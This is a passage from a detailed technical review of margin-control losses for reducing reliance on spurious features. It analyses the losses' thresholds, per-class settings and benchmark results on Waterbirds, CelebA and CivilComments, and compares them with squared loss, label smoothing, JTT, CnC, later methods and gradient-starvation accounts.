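1 + exp(s) = s exp(s), or s − 1 = exp(−s).

The solution is s = 1.278, so v = T exp(−s) = T(s − 1) = 0.278T. The damped margin therefore peaks at 0.278T, where the raw margin is 1.278T. Puli and colleagues give 0.278T as the margin that minimises the loss in the main text of their paper, but that is the damped margin, not the raw one. Their appendix uses the correct factor of 1.278.

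Beyond the threshold, v falls back towards zero and the loss rises towards log 2 (0.693), its value at a margin of zero. For T = 1 the minimum loss is 0.564, so it rises by only 0.13. Because the loss levels off, it isn't convex, and its corrective gradient fades exponentially. For T = 1, the gradient weight is never below −0.045, and at a margin of 20 it is about −0.00000002. An example that overshoots that far keeps its large margin unless updates from other examples reduce it.

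A higher temperature moves this problem to larger margins. With T = 4, the threshold is 5.11 and the minimum loss is 0.284, so the model has to be much more confident before σ-damp begins to restrain it.

### Classes of unequal size

In Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, one class makes up more than 75% of the training examples. Puli and colleagues argue that, with this imbalance, limiting all margins could lead a model to reduce the loss on the common class first and overfit the rare one. In the extreme case, the model would predict the common class for every input.

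The concern is plausible, but the effect appears modest in a simple calculation. Suppose 85% of the examples belong to one class, and a model gives every input the same output. With SD and λ = 0.1, the best constant output lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.555, and a perfect classifier lowers it to 0.407. Ignoring the input thus achieves 48% of the possible reduction, compared with 39% under cross-entropy.

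Puli and colleagues therefore used versions of the losses with separate settings (temperatures and output targets) for each class.

#### Temperatures

σ-stitch and σ-damp have a temperature T_y for each class. For σ-stitch with a threshold of 1, the loss is cross-entropy applied to

- T_y m if m ≤ 1
- T_y (2 − m) if m > 1.

For σ-damp the input to cross-entropy is

T_y × 1.278m × (1 − σ(1.278m)).

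The factor of 1.278 puts the minimum at a margin of 1, so the threshold is the same for both classes in both losses, and only the size of the loss changes. At a margin of zero, the gradient weight is 0.5T_y for σ-stitch and about 0.32T_y for σ-damp. If training starts with outputs near zero, temperatures of 1 and 4 therefore initially have nearly the same effect as counting every example of the second class four times.

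For σ-stitch, a high temperature also widens the range of margins with near-zero loss. With T_y = 12, the loss is below 0.001 at every margin between 0.58 and 1.42, so it does little to push examples of that class toward a single margin. For the negative class, Puli and colleagues tried temperatures of 1 and 2 with both σ-stitch and σ-damp. For the positive class, they tried 2, 4, 8 and 12 with σ-stitch, and 2 and 4 with σ-damp. The positive temperature was always higher, presumably because the rarer class had the label +1.

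#### Output targets

SD and marg-log have an output target γ_y for each class. The penalties become

- λ(f(x) − γ_y)² for SD
- λ log(1 + (f(x) − γ_y)²) for marg-log.

These targets move the threshold, but the margin at the minimum differs from the target because cross-entropy pulls the output further in the correct direction. Puli and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 and searched the targets below, except that for CivilComments they tried only 1 and 2 for the positive class. Their appendix describes both targets as positive, although the search also included 0 and −1 for the negative class.

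| Class | Output target | Threshold margin, SD | Threshold margin, marg-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1.74 | 2.22 |
| Positive | 2 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| Positive | 2.5 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| Positive | 3 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Negative | −1 | 1.74 | 2.22 |
| Negative | 0 | 1.18 | 2.65 |
| Negative | 1 | 0.68 | 3.01 |

A target of 1 for the negative class is on the wrong side of zero. Under SD, this target reduces the class's margin to 0.68, which is still a correct prediction. But under marg-log, it raises the margin to 3.01, because the logarithmic penalty weakens with distance from the target.

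On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned λ and γ separately for each class, four hyperparameters in all, and this appeared to work better than plain SD. The medical imaging paper also tuned both for each class. Its grid of six values of λ and four of γ per class has 576 combinations, and in one experiment the settings were chosen on the test data. Puli and colleagues used 12 pairs of targets for the image datasets. With two learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, this gives 96 combinations for SD or marg-log, compared with 8 for cross-entropy.

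#### Equal margins within a class

If the two classes have different output targets, a model that minimises the loss has a different margin for each class. This is enough to exclude the spurious feature in the linear task, provided the model has an intercept, a constant c added to every output. A model that uses only the stable feature has margins of w_y + c on the positive class and w_y − c on the negative class, so margins of 3.20 and 0.68, for example, require w_y = 1.94 and c = 1.26. Each class contains majority and minority examples, so the argument for a single common margin applies within each class, and the spurious weight is still zero when there are fewer features than examples.

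The intercept also makes the model assign doubtful cases to the positive class. In this example, an input whose stable feature is 0 has an output of 1.26. If the positive class is the rare one, its accuracy rises regardless of the spurious feature's value. The worst group in CelebA, blond men, belongs to the rare class. Output targets can therefore raise worst-group accuracy without reducing the network's reliance on gender, and temperatures can do the same because they resemble class weights.

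### Older losses with a target margin

Several losses with a finite target margin existed before 2023, and their inventors had other purposes in mind.

#### Squared loss

The oldest is the squared difference between the output and the label. For labels of +1 and −1 it is a function of the margin alone:

(f(x) − y)² = (m − 1)².

This is a margin-control loss with a threshold of 1. It is convex, and for margins above 1, its gradient grows in proportion to their distance from 1.

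SD closely resembles squared loss when the margin m is near zero. There, cross-entropy is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8, and adding SD's penalty λm² gives a parabola with its minimum at m = 1/(4λ + 0.5). For λ = 0.1 this is 1.11, close to the exact minimum of 1.18. The two losses differ more on badly misclassified examples. At a margin of −5, the gradient weight is 12 under squared loss, 2.0 under SD and 0.99 under σ-stitch, so a few wrong labels distort training more under squared loss.

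Ordinary least-squares regression exactly solves the synthetic linear task on which cross-entropy fails. The stable feature equals the label, so with at least as many examples as features, regression gives that feature a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0. Puli and colleagues compared their losses on the benchmarks with cross-entropy and with more elaborate methods for spurious features, but not with squared loss, so their results do not show whether the new losses are better than squared loss.

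In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) tested whether squared loss is good enough for ordinary classification by comparing it with cross-entropy on 28 combinations of network and dataset from language, speech and vision. They mostly used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy. Squared loss did as well or better on 22 of the 28. Its advantage was clearest in language and speech. Cross-entropy was slightly ahead in vision, mainly because of one network on ImageNet, where it reached 77.0% accuracy against 74.6% for squared loss.

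Hui and Belkin had to adjust the formula for problems with many classes. The plain version sets a target of 1 for the correct class's output and 0 for all the others. On ImageNet, they raised the correct class's target to 30 and multiplied its term by 15. Their experiments did not concern spurious features, but they do show that using a finite target margin usually sacrifices little ordinary accuracy.

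#### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a probability q slightly below 1 and gives the wrong class the remaining 1 − q. In a task with two classes, the loss is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

Since −log σ(−m) equals m + log(1 + exp(−m)), this simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − q)m.

Label smoothing is therefore cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the margin, where SD has a penalty proportional to its square. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(m) = q, so the target margin is

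m = log(q/(1 − q)).

The threshold is 2.94 for q = 0.95 and 2.20 for q = 0.9. Matching the threshold of SD with λ = 0.1 would require q to be about 0.76, which is far more smoothing than usual. The loss is convex, and its downward push on the margin levels off at 1 − q, so for q = 0.95 the gradient weight of a very confident example is −0.05. This push is stronger than that of marg-log or σ-damp with the settings in the table, but much weaker than that of SD. People normally use label smoothing to curb overconfidence, not to deal with spurious features.

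#### Margin-variance methods

A third approach penalises the spread of the margins directly. *Large Margin Distribution Machine* (2013) starts from the support vector machine, whose hard-margin version finds the max-margin classifier. It keeps the condition that every margin is at least 1 and minimises, up to constant factors,

squared norm + λ₁ × (variance of the margins) − λ₂ × (mean of the margins).

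If λ₁ and λ₂ are both zero, the result is the max-margin classifier. If λ₂ stays at zero and λ₁ grows without limit, the variance goes to zero wherever the data allow it, and the result approaches the smallest-norm uniform-margin classifier.

The transition is visible in the three-example dataset used earlier, where the second feature always equals the label and the first varies in size. We use half the squared norm, as is standard for support vector machines, and set λ₂ to zero.

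| λ₁ | Weights | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | (0.14, 0.86) | 1, 1.27, 1.55 |
| 10 | (0.02, 0.98) | 1, 1.04, 1.07 |

The mean term can work against uniform margins. In the linear task with B = 10 and a minority of 10%, each unit of weight on the spurious feature raises the mean margin by 8, while each unit on the stable feature raises it by 1. Rewarding a large mean therefore favours the spurious feature, unless the variance penalty outweighs the reward.

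These methods were meant to improve accuracy on new data of the same kind. *Optimal Margin Distribution Machine* (2016) also aims for a large mean margin and a small variance, and credits the idea to a theoretical result from 2013. *On the Optimization of Margin Distribution* (2022) criticises the variance penalty because it can hold back some large margins, and proposes semi-variance instead, which normally counts only deviations below the mean. The objection is reasonable for ordinary classification, where a large margin on an easy example does no harm. In a task with a spurious feature, however, the large margins may belong to the majority examples, and margin-control losses are designed to hold those margins back.

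## Experiments comparing uniform-margin losses with standard training

Puli and colleagues tested the four margin-control losses on two synthetic problems and on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. The losses beat standard training in every comparison. The synthetic results follow closely from the theory, but the benchmark results have several possible explanations.

### Synthetic data

On the linear task with 1,000 examples and 300 features, standard training stayed below 50% test accuracy even after 100,000 epochs. The same linear model reached 100% or nearly 100% within 5,000 epochs with each of the four margin-control losses. The paper describes the accuracy of σ-damp as "near perfect" in one place and as 100% in another. Under σ-damp, the training losses of the majority and minority groups stayed about equal, as uniform margins would produce.

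With fewer features than examples, Theorem 2 predicts this result for any loss that makes the margins uniform, including squared loss.

In the second problem, described earlier, a two-layer network with 200 hidden units stayed below 40% test accuracy after standard training. The same network reached 100% with any of the four margin-control losses. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only linear models. The network has over 20,000 weights and could evidently fit the minority examples using noise, since it did so after standard training.

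The inputs contained only 98 noise features for 3,000 examples. The calculations for linear models suggest that uniform margins stop protecting against the spurious feature when features outnumber examples. Puli and colleagues report no synthetic experiment under those conditions.

### Design of the benchmark experiments

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for CelebA and Waterbirds. For CivilComments they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained for 20 epochs on CelebA, 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CivilComments, using the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW, and averaged the results over two random seeds.

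They also ran two existing methods that do not need group annotations for training. Both first train one model in the standard way, then use its behaviour to guess which examples belong to the minority.

- Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) collects the training examples that the first model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, giving those examples extra weight. The search covered weights of 20 to 100 for the image datasets and 4 to 6 for CivilComments.
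- Correct-n-Contrast (CnC, 2022) uses the first model's predictions, or clusters in its internal representations, as a guess at the spurious feature. A second model then learns similar representations for examples that share a label but differ in the guessed feature, and dissimilar ones for examples that share the guessed feature but differ in label.

These methods work best when the first model relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. Suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the examples, and that the first model's prediction differs from the spurious feature in a fraction ε of each group. The minority's share of the first model's errors is then

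(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For Waterbirds, where ρ is 0.95, 72% of the errors are minority examples when ε is 0.02. When ε is 0.2, the share drops to 17%, so extra weight on the errors would mostly go to majority examples. A first model that fits the whole training set makes no errors, so its training length needs careful tuning.

Every method was tuned over two learning rates (10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for images, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for text) and four strengths of weight decay from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. These eight combinations were multiplied by the number of combinations of each method's own settings. The table gives the totals and the approximate training times on one GPU, in the order CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments.

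| Method | Combinations searched | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8, 8, 8 | 20, 1, 60 |
| σ-damp | 24, 24, 24 | 20, 1, 60 |
| σ-stitch | 56, 56, 56 | 20, 1, 60 |
| SD and marg-log (each) | 96, 96, 48 | 20, 1, 60 |
| JTT | 48, 72, 48 | 80, 6, 120 |
| CnC | 64, 64, 96 | 180, 8, 360 |

Training with a margin-control loss takes no longer per epoch than training with cross-entropy, but tuning takes longer. At these speeds, searching every hyperparameter combination on CelebA with one seed takes about 53 hours for standard training, 640 for SD, 1,280 for JTT and 3,840 for CnC.

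### Results with group annotations for validation

In the first comparison, Puli and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, using its group annotations. Earlier work on JTT and CnC did the same. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the two seeds.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
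|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8 ± 2.4 | 72.8 ± 9.4 | 60.1 ± 0.4 |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 4.0 | 75.2 ± 4.6 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
| CnC | 68.0 ± 1.8 | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.2 |
| SD | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 81.4 ± 2.5 | 69.9 ± 1.1 |
| Marg-log | 78.2 ± 1.9 | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 68.4 ± 1.8 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 ± 3.4 | 81.1 ± 2.2 | 67.8 ± 2.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 ± 1.1 | 79.4 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 0.4 |

The margin-control losses gained 6.6 to 10.0 points over standard training on CelebA, 5.1 to 9.7 on Waterbirds and 7.7 to 9.8 on CivilComments. They also beat both two-stage methods on Waterbirds. CnC did about as well as the margin-control losses on CelebA, and JTT matched the best of them on CivilComments. SD was the strongest of the four margin-control losses overall, although it is the oldest and simplest.

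Two seeds are too few to settle the smaller differences. On CelebA, standard training has a mean of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 9.4, which implies that the better of its two runs reached 79.4% or 82.2%, depending on whether the paper used the sample or the population formula. Either figure is at least as good as the average for σ-damp. The gains on CivilComments and SD's gain on Waterbirds are much larger than the variation between seeds.

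### Results without group annotations

Group annotations are often unavailable for validation as well as for training, so Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison in what they call the nuisance-free setting. They chose hyperparameters and stopping epochs by label-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. They argue that, when a perfect stable feature exists, only a model that relies mainly on it can reach the highest validation accuracy.

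| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 57.5 ± 5.8 | 60.7 ± 1.5 |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 4.0 | 53.3 ± 3.3 | 53.4 ± 2.1 |
| CnC | 60.0 ± 8.0 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 61.4 ± 1.9 |
| SD | 78.7 ± 1.4 | 70.3 ± 0.3 | 67.8 ± 1.3 |
| Marg-log | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 74.2 ± 1.4 | 66.8 ± 0.2 |
| σ-stitch | 74.5 ± 1.2 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 1.0 |
| σ-damp | 74.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.3 | 65.6 ± 0.2 |

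Every margin-control loss had a higher average than every other method on all three datasets. JTT dropped the most without annotations, by 22 points on CelebA and 16 on CivilComments, where it fell below standard training. These results are the strongest practical argument for the new losses, because a method that needs group annotations to choose its settings is of little use when there are none.

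The problem still partly affects these losses. On CelebA, SD fell by 11 points, marg-log and σ-damp by nearly 9, and σ-stitch by 4. A model can fail on blond men and still have high label-balanced accuracy, because blond men are a small part of the blond class.

Scores on Waterbirds changed much less, and the design of the dataset may explain why. In the validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so label-balanced accuracy equals the average accuracy over the four groups, and waterbirds on land count as much as any other group. Computing this metric doesn't require group annotations, but whoever built the validation set must have known the groups. CelebA is therefore a better test of this setting.

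Together, the two tables compare four losses with standard training on three datasets, using two ways of choosing settings. All 24 differences are in the same direction, but the comparisons share only six baseline averages, so they provide much less evidence than 24 separate experiments would.

### Published scores for JTT and CnC

JTT and CnC scored much lower on the image datasets in these experiments than in other papers. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) lists scores for both methods on all three benchmarks. Garg and colleagues quote scores from earlier papers for the two image datasets.

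| Method and source | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Puli and colleagues | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| JTT, Han and Zou | 81.5 | 83.8 | 69.3 |
| JTT, Garg and colleagues | 81.1 | 86.7 | – |
| CnC, Puli and colleagues | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| CnC, Han and Zou | 88.8 | 88.5 | 68.9 |
| CnC, Garg and colleagues | 88.8 | 88.5 | – |
| Best margin-control loss | 82.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |

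Based on scores reported in other papers, CnC beats the best margin-control loss by 6 points on CelebA and 8 on Waterbirds. JTT beats the best margin-control loss by 3 to 6 points on Waterbirds but is slightly behind it on CelebA. By these scores, the claim that margin-control losses match or outperform two-stage methods holds only on CivilComments and, for the comparison with JTT, on CelebA.

Puli and colleagues attribute CnC's low Waterbirds score to their choice of training settings. The original CnC used first-stage settings, such as a weight decay of 1, that earlier studies of the same dataset had found to produce strong reliance on the background. The resulting first model predicted the background correctly for 94.7% of the images. To avoid using this prior knowledge, Puli and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay for both stages, chose them by the performance of the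 second model, and tried no weight decay above 0.1.

This is a reasonable way to compare methods on an unfamiliar dataset, where nobody knows in advance which settings make the first model rely on the spurious feature. It does not show how well CnC can perform when those settings are known. JTT also depends on a suitable first model, so the limited range of weight decay may have hurt it too, but Puli and colleagues do not discuss JTT's low score.

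Their results for standard training, by contrast, are not unusually low. They report 72.8% on CelebA and 70.8% on Waterbirds, while Han and Zou report 47.7% and 62.6%. The advantage over standard training therefore does not come from a weak baseline.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Standard training did relatively well on CelebA because Puli and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay. Only two of the eight combinations gave it a worst-group accuracy above 60%, and the best beat some of the others by more than 20 points. Every margin-control loss stayed above 70% with all eight combinations.

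Puli and colleagues think the best run of standard training controlled margins by accident, because its large learning rate and strong weight decay made optimisation unstable and kept the model from maximising its margins. Less memorisation would explain the run's result equally well. In a comparison run with a lower learning rate, the minority group had a higher loss than the majority group on both training and test images.

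*Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group Accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022) had already drawn attention to these settings. According to Puli and colleagues' summary, tuning the learning rate and weight decay let standard training perform about as well as JTT, which is consistent with either explanation.

The sensitivity study also treats the methods unequally. For each of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, Puli and colleagues used group annotations to tune the margin-control losses' own settings. SD's score for each combination is therefore the best result from 12 pairs of output targets, while standard training had nothing left to tune. The study shows that a well-tuned margin-control loss tolerates a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, but it is unknown whether an untuned one would.

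Earlier results for SD also show the effect of tuning. When Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the penalty, they reported that it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from about 40% to about 83%. Puli and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy for SD, 81.4%, but 72.8% for standard training. The gain shrank from over 40 points to under 9, almost entirely because the baseline improved.

### Class balance as an alternative explanation

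The margin-control losses had another advantage that may be unrelated to uniform margins. Puli and colleagues gave them separate settings for the two classes, which standard training did not have. As explained earlier, these settings can favour the rare class.

On CivilComments, class balancing alone could account for the whole gain from the margin-control losses. These losses scored between 67.8% and 69.9%, compared with a baseline of 60.1%, but Koh and colleagues reached 69.2% just by balancing the two classes. JTT, which gives extra weight to misclassified comments, reached the same level.

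CelebA and Waterbirds have the same difficulty, because blond men and waterbirds on land both belong to the rare class.

The size of the hyperparameter search alone is a less convincing explanation. σ-damp had 24 combinations, compared with 8 for standard training and 96 for SD, yet its results were close to those of SD on CelebA and CivilComments. JTT and CnC had searches similar in size to those of the margin-control losses but did worse on Waterbirds.

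To separate the effect of uniform margins from that of per-class tuning, one could compare cross-entropy that has a tuned weight for each class with a margin-control loss that has the same freedom. If uniform margins matter, the margin-control loss should still do better than class-weighted cross-entropy, and so should squared loss and label smoothing, which also have finite target margins. The published benchmark comparison includes none of these controls.

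The explanation also implies that, among models that favour the rare class equally, those with more similar margins across the majority and minority groups should have higher worst-group accuracy. The spread of margins must be measured within each class, since the losses can set a different target for each. On the benchmarks, Puli and colleagues show loss curves by group only for standard training, so they do not establish that the margin-control losses made margins uniform there.

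Their two benchmark tables also omit average accuracy, which methods that raise worst-group accuracy often lower. In Han and Zou's comparison on CelebA, for example, average accuracy is 94.9% with standard training and 88.1% with JTT. It is unclear from the two tables whether the margin-control losses also lower average accuracy, or by how much.

### Mislabelled photographs in CelebA

If hair colour determined every label in CelebA, a model that used only hair colour would score 100% in all four groups. To find out why their models scored well below this, Puli and colleagues removed the correlation between hair colour and gender by cutting all four groups to equal size, which left about 5,000 photographs. They trained a network on these with σ-damp, and its worst-group accuracy was 89%.

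They then looked at photographs that this network misclassified and found that many were mislabeled. Their examples include a blond man labeled "not blond" and a woman without blond hair labeled "blond". They conclude that margin-control losses improve on standard training even when the stable feature does not determine the label.

The finding also weakens the link between the theory and the CelebA results. A classifier that uses only hair colour gives correctly labelled photographs a positive margin and mislabelled ones a negative margin, so its margins are not uniform. To reach the same margin on every photograph, a network would have to memorise the wrong labels. The margin-control losses may still help, but the uniform-margin guarantee no longer explains why.

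Both labeling mistakes above match the spurious correlation, since most blond people in the dataset are women. If such mistakes were common, gender would help predict the recorded label even for someone who could see the hair perfectly. Part of a network's reliance on gender would then come from the labels, and the usual explanation would partly apply. Two examples are too few to show that such mistakes are common, and Puli and colleagues do not report how the mistakes divide by gender.

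The network was trained on only a small part of the training photographs, so 89% is not the highest accuracy possible on the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues had trained a large network with cross-entropy on a similar subset and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the gap to count as evidence for σ-damp. Puli and colleagues suggest comparing the losses on such subsets as future work.

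### Later results on the same benchmarks

Worst-group accuracies on these datasets have risen since 2023, and the margin-control losses no longer score among the best. Methods with access to group annotations still have an advantage, so the comparison has to account for annotations.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) offers the closest comparison for the margin-control results without annotations. Its method, PRUSC, takes a network trained in the standard way and clusters the training examples by their internal representations, assuming that examples with the same spurious feature lie close together. It then removes about half of the network's weights, chosen so that examples of the same class move together even if they began in different clusters. Finally, it briefly trains the network further on a class-balanced subset. PRUSC used no group annotations for training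 or for choosing settings, and averaged 89.7% on CelebA and 82.5% on Waterbirds over five runs. The best margin-control scores without annotations were 76.7% and 78.7%.

Two-stage methods depend on guesses about group membership, which Han and Zou improve with a method called GIC. GIC compares the training data with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. It looks for a feature that predicts the label well in the training data but relates to the label differently in the second dataset, since a stable feature would relate to it the same way in both. A second training stage then blends examples from different inferred groups. GIC needs no group annotations for training, although Han and Zou used them on the validation set to decide when to stop training.

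*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher scores using annotations for the training set as well. Its method, SCER, trains on the loss of the worst group. It also penalizes the classifier for following directions in which groups with the same label differ, and rewards it for following directions that separate the classes within one background or gender.

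The table lists these results alongside those for the margin-control losses. It also includes SPARE, a 2024 method that infers groups early in training and samples them evenly, using scores quoted by Le and colleagues.

| Method | Group annotations | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best margin-control loss (2023) | none | 76.7 | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| PRUSC (2024) | none | 89.7 | 82.5 | – |
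| Best margin-control loss (2023) | validation | 82.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| GIC (2024) | validation | 89.4 | 86.3 | 72.5 |
| SPARE (2024) | validation | 90.3 | 91.6 | – |
| SCER (2025) | training | 91.4 | 91.2 | 74.0 |

The figures come from papers that used different optimisers and search ranges, so gaps of a point or two mean little. On CelebA, however, the best margin-control loss trails PRUSC by 13 points without annotations, and trails SPARE by more than 7 points with annotations for validation. CivilComments has seen less progress, with only about 4 points between SD and SCER.

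Higher scores for other methods undermine the suggestion by Puli and colleagues that a better loss makes more elaborate methods unnecessary. They do not refute the margin-based explanation, because PRUSC and SCER alter a network's internal representations, and either could be combined with a different loss on the output.

There has been little independent testing to help settle how much the losses contribute. Han and Zou, Le and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all leave SD and the other margin-control losses out of their main comparisons. The medical imaging paper discussed earlier tested SD independently, but on different data. No independent test of marg-log, σ-stitch or σ-damp on these three benchmarks appears to have come out by October 2026, so the evidence for them still comes from two runs per setting by the group that proposed them.

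## Other explanations of reliance on spurious features

Spectral decoupling (SD) did best of the four margin-control losses on the benchmarks, but its inventors derived it from a different explanation of why networks neglect useful features. Other researchers attribute this neglect to the order in which networks learn features, the size and spread of the groups, or the memorisation of minority examples. These explanations overlap with the margin-based one and differ most clearly in what they imply for a network trained with a uniform-margin loss.

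### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation". In its model, every example of a class has one feature and only some also have a second. The network soon classifies every example confidently from the first feature, which leaves little gradient for learning the second.

The cause is the shrinking gradient weight described earlier. Once a network uses the background to classify a photograph with a margin of 5, the photograph contributes 1/75 as much to learning about the bird as it did at the start of training.

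*Gradient Starvation* turns this idea into a theorem about very wide networks, whose output stays close to a linear function of the parameters throughout training. Each example then has a fixed vector, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The paper multiplies each vector by the example's label and defines features as the principal directions of the resulting vectors. A feature's strength is its singular value, and the network's response to the feature is a sum of the margins, weighted by how much of the feature each example contains. One feature starves another if increasing the first one's strength lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that under cross-entropy with light weight decay, a stronger feature starves a weaker one if the two overlap only slightly.

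A case with two examples shows the size of the effect. Suppose the first feature has weights 0.8 and 0.6 in the two examples, and the second has weights −0.6 and 0.8. The second feature's strength is fixed at 2, and the weight decay is λ = 1. Increasing the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 then raises the response to that feature from 1.46 to 3.62 and lowers the response to the second from 0.21 to 0.16.

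#### Evidence from crescents and coloured digits

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. After a slight shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some points. Spectral decoupling (SD) restored the curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam did not.

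They also used Coloured MNIST, in which the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Cross-entropy reached 23.7% test accuracy and SD 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale images, which cannot use colour, reached 73.0%.

The researchers then removed the digits and showed the networks only the colours. The cross-entropy and SD networks both scored 9.4%, so both still predicted the label from colour. The SD network was much less confident in these predictions, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that a network trained with SD still learns the spurious feature but can learn others as well.

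If that is right, making margins uniform should add the stable feature without removing the spurious one, but Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues implies that the spurious weight is zero. Coloured MNIST cannot be used to test which is correct, because a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so shape does not determine the label and even the ideal classifier would use colour. The SD network's training accuracy was 70.0%, whereas a rule based on colour alone would score about 85%. The researchers also chose the settings using the test data, as earlier work on this dataset had done, so the experiment shows only that SD can shift a network towards shape when it is tuned to do so.

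#### What SD decouples

SD penalises the outputs instead of the parameters, which is equivalent to penalising each feature's direction in proportion to its squared strength. Pezeshki and colleagues show that the features then no longer interact in their equations, which is why they call the method "decoupling".

Their equations describe one auxiliary variable per example, which equals that example's gradient weight at the optimum. They acknowledge that optimising these variables can follow a different path from ordinary training of the parameters, although both reach the same solution. The proof therefore applies to the trained network but not to the order in which it learned its features.

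If the network can set every margin independently, SD brings each one to the threshold, so the decoupled solution is a uniform-margin classifier. In the two-example case, SD with λ = 0.1 gives both examples a margin of 1.63, and the responses to the two features are 2.28 and 0.33 regardless of the features' strengths.

Setting the margins independently requires at least as many parameters as examples. With that many parameters, uniform margins no longer guarantee reliance on the stable feature, so a fully decoupled linear classifier can still get most new minority examples wrong.

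#### The objection from the linear task

Puli and colleagues object that the starvation theorem does not cover their linear task. The theorem assumes that each feature belongs mainly to one example, which makes the examples nearly perpendicular. But in the linear task with B = 10, two examples with the same label and the same spurious feature have an inner product of 101 plus a random term from the noise. Yet SD reaches 100% test accuracy on this task. They conclude that the theory does not explain SD's success, whereas uniform margins explain the success of all four losses.

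The objection is correct about the proof but weaker against the mechanism. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for starvation, so starvation may still occur when that condition fails. In the linear task, the spurious feature gets the larger weight at the first step and quickly raises the margins of the majority examples, which make up nine-tenths of the data. This reduces their gradient, as gradient starvation requires.

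Pezeshki and colleagues could also reply that their argument for SD, unlike the starvation theorem, allows any amount of overlap between features. But that argument needs as many parameters as examples, and the linear task has 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Their theory, unlike Theorem 2, therefore does not account for SD's success on this task, though the reason is different from the one given in the objection.

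Gradient starvation could also explain why the model trained with cross-entropy on this task relied on the spurious feature more than the max-margin classifier would, since small gradients only slowly reduce the model's early reliance on that feature.

### Which feature the network learns first

Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one feature faster than the others, and many researchers attribute this difference to simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Puli and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that networks learn a linear function before a nonlinear one in the first epoch. They also cite experiments from the same year in which networks relied on a feature that a linear model could use, even though a nonlinear feature predicted the label better.

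Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the spurious feature to lead. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and stable features, and let α be the majority's share of the data. They prove for very wide networks that if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

there is an initial period in which the expected margin is positive on majority examples and negative on minority examples. The factor 2α − 1 appears because minority examples cancel part of the majority's push towards the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, where α is 0.95, the background would need to be only 11% stronger than the bird. In the linear task the condition is 80 > 1, which matches the first gradient step.

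The theorem does not give the length of this period, and the two strengths are hard to measure in a real network. Fazla and Hashemi give indirect evidence from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They separated the bird from the background in photographs of landbirds on land, and recorded the network's output for each part during training. The output for the background settled much sooner than that for the bird.

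Puli and colleagues reject simplicity bias as a full explanation for two reasons. First, simplicity bias describes the start of training and does not explain why the network fails to learn the stable feature later. Second, it contrasts linear features with nonlinear ones, but both features in their task are linear. Fazla and Hashemi's condition weakens the second reason, because it concerns strength and does not require the stable feature to be nonlinear. Shrinking gradients can explain the later failure, because they can preserve the simple feature's early lead long after it has stopped being easier to learn.

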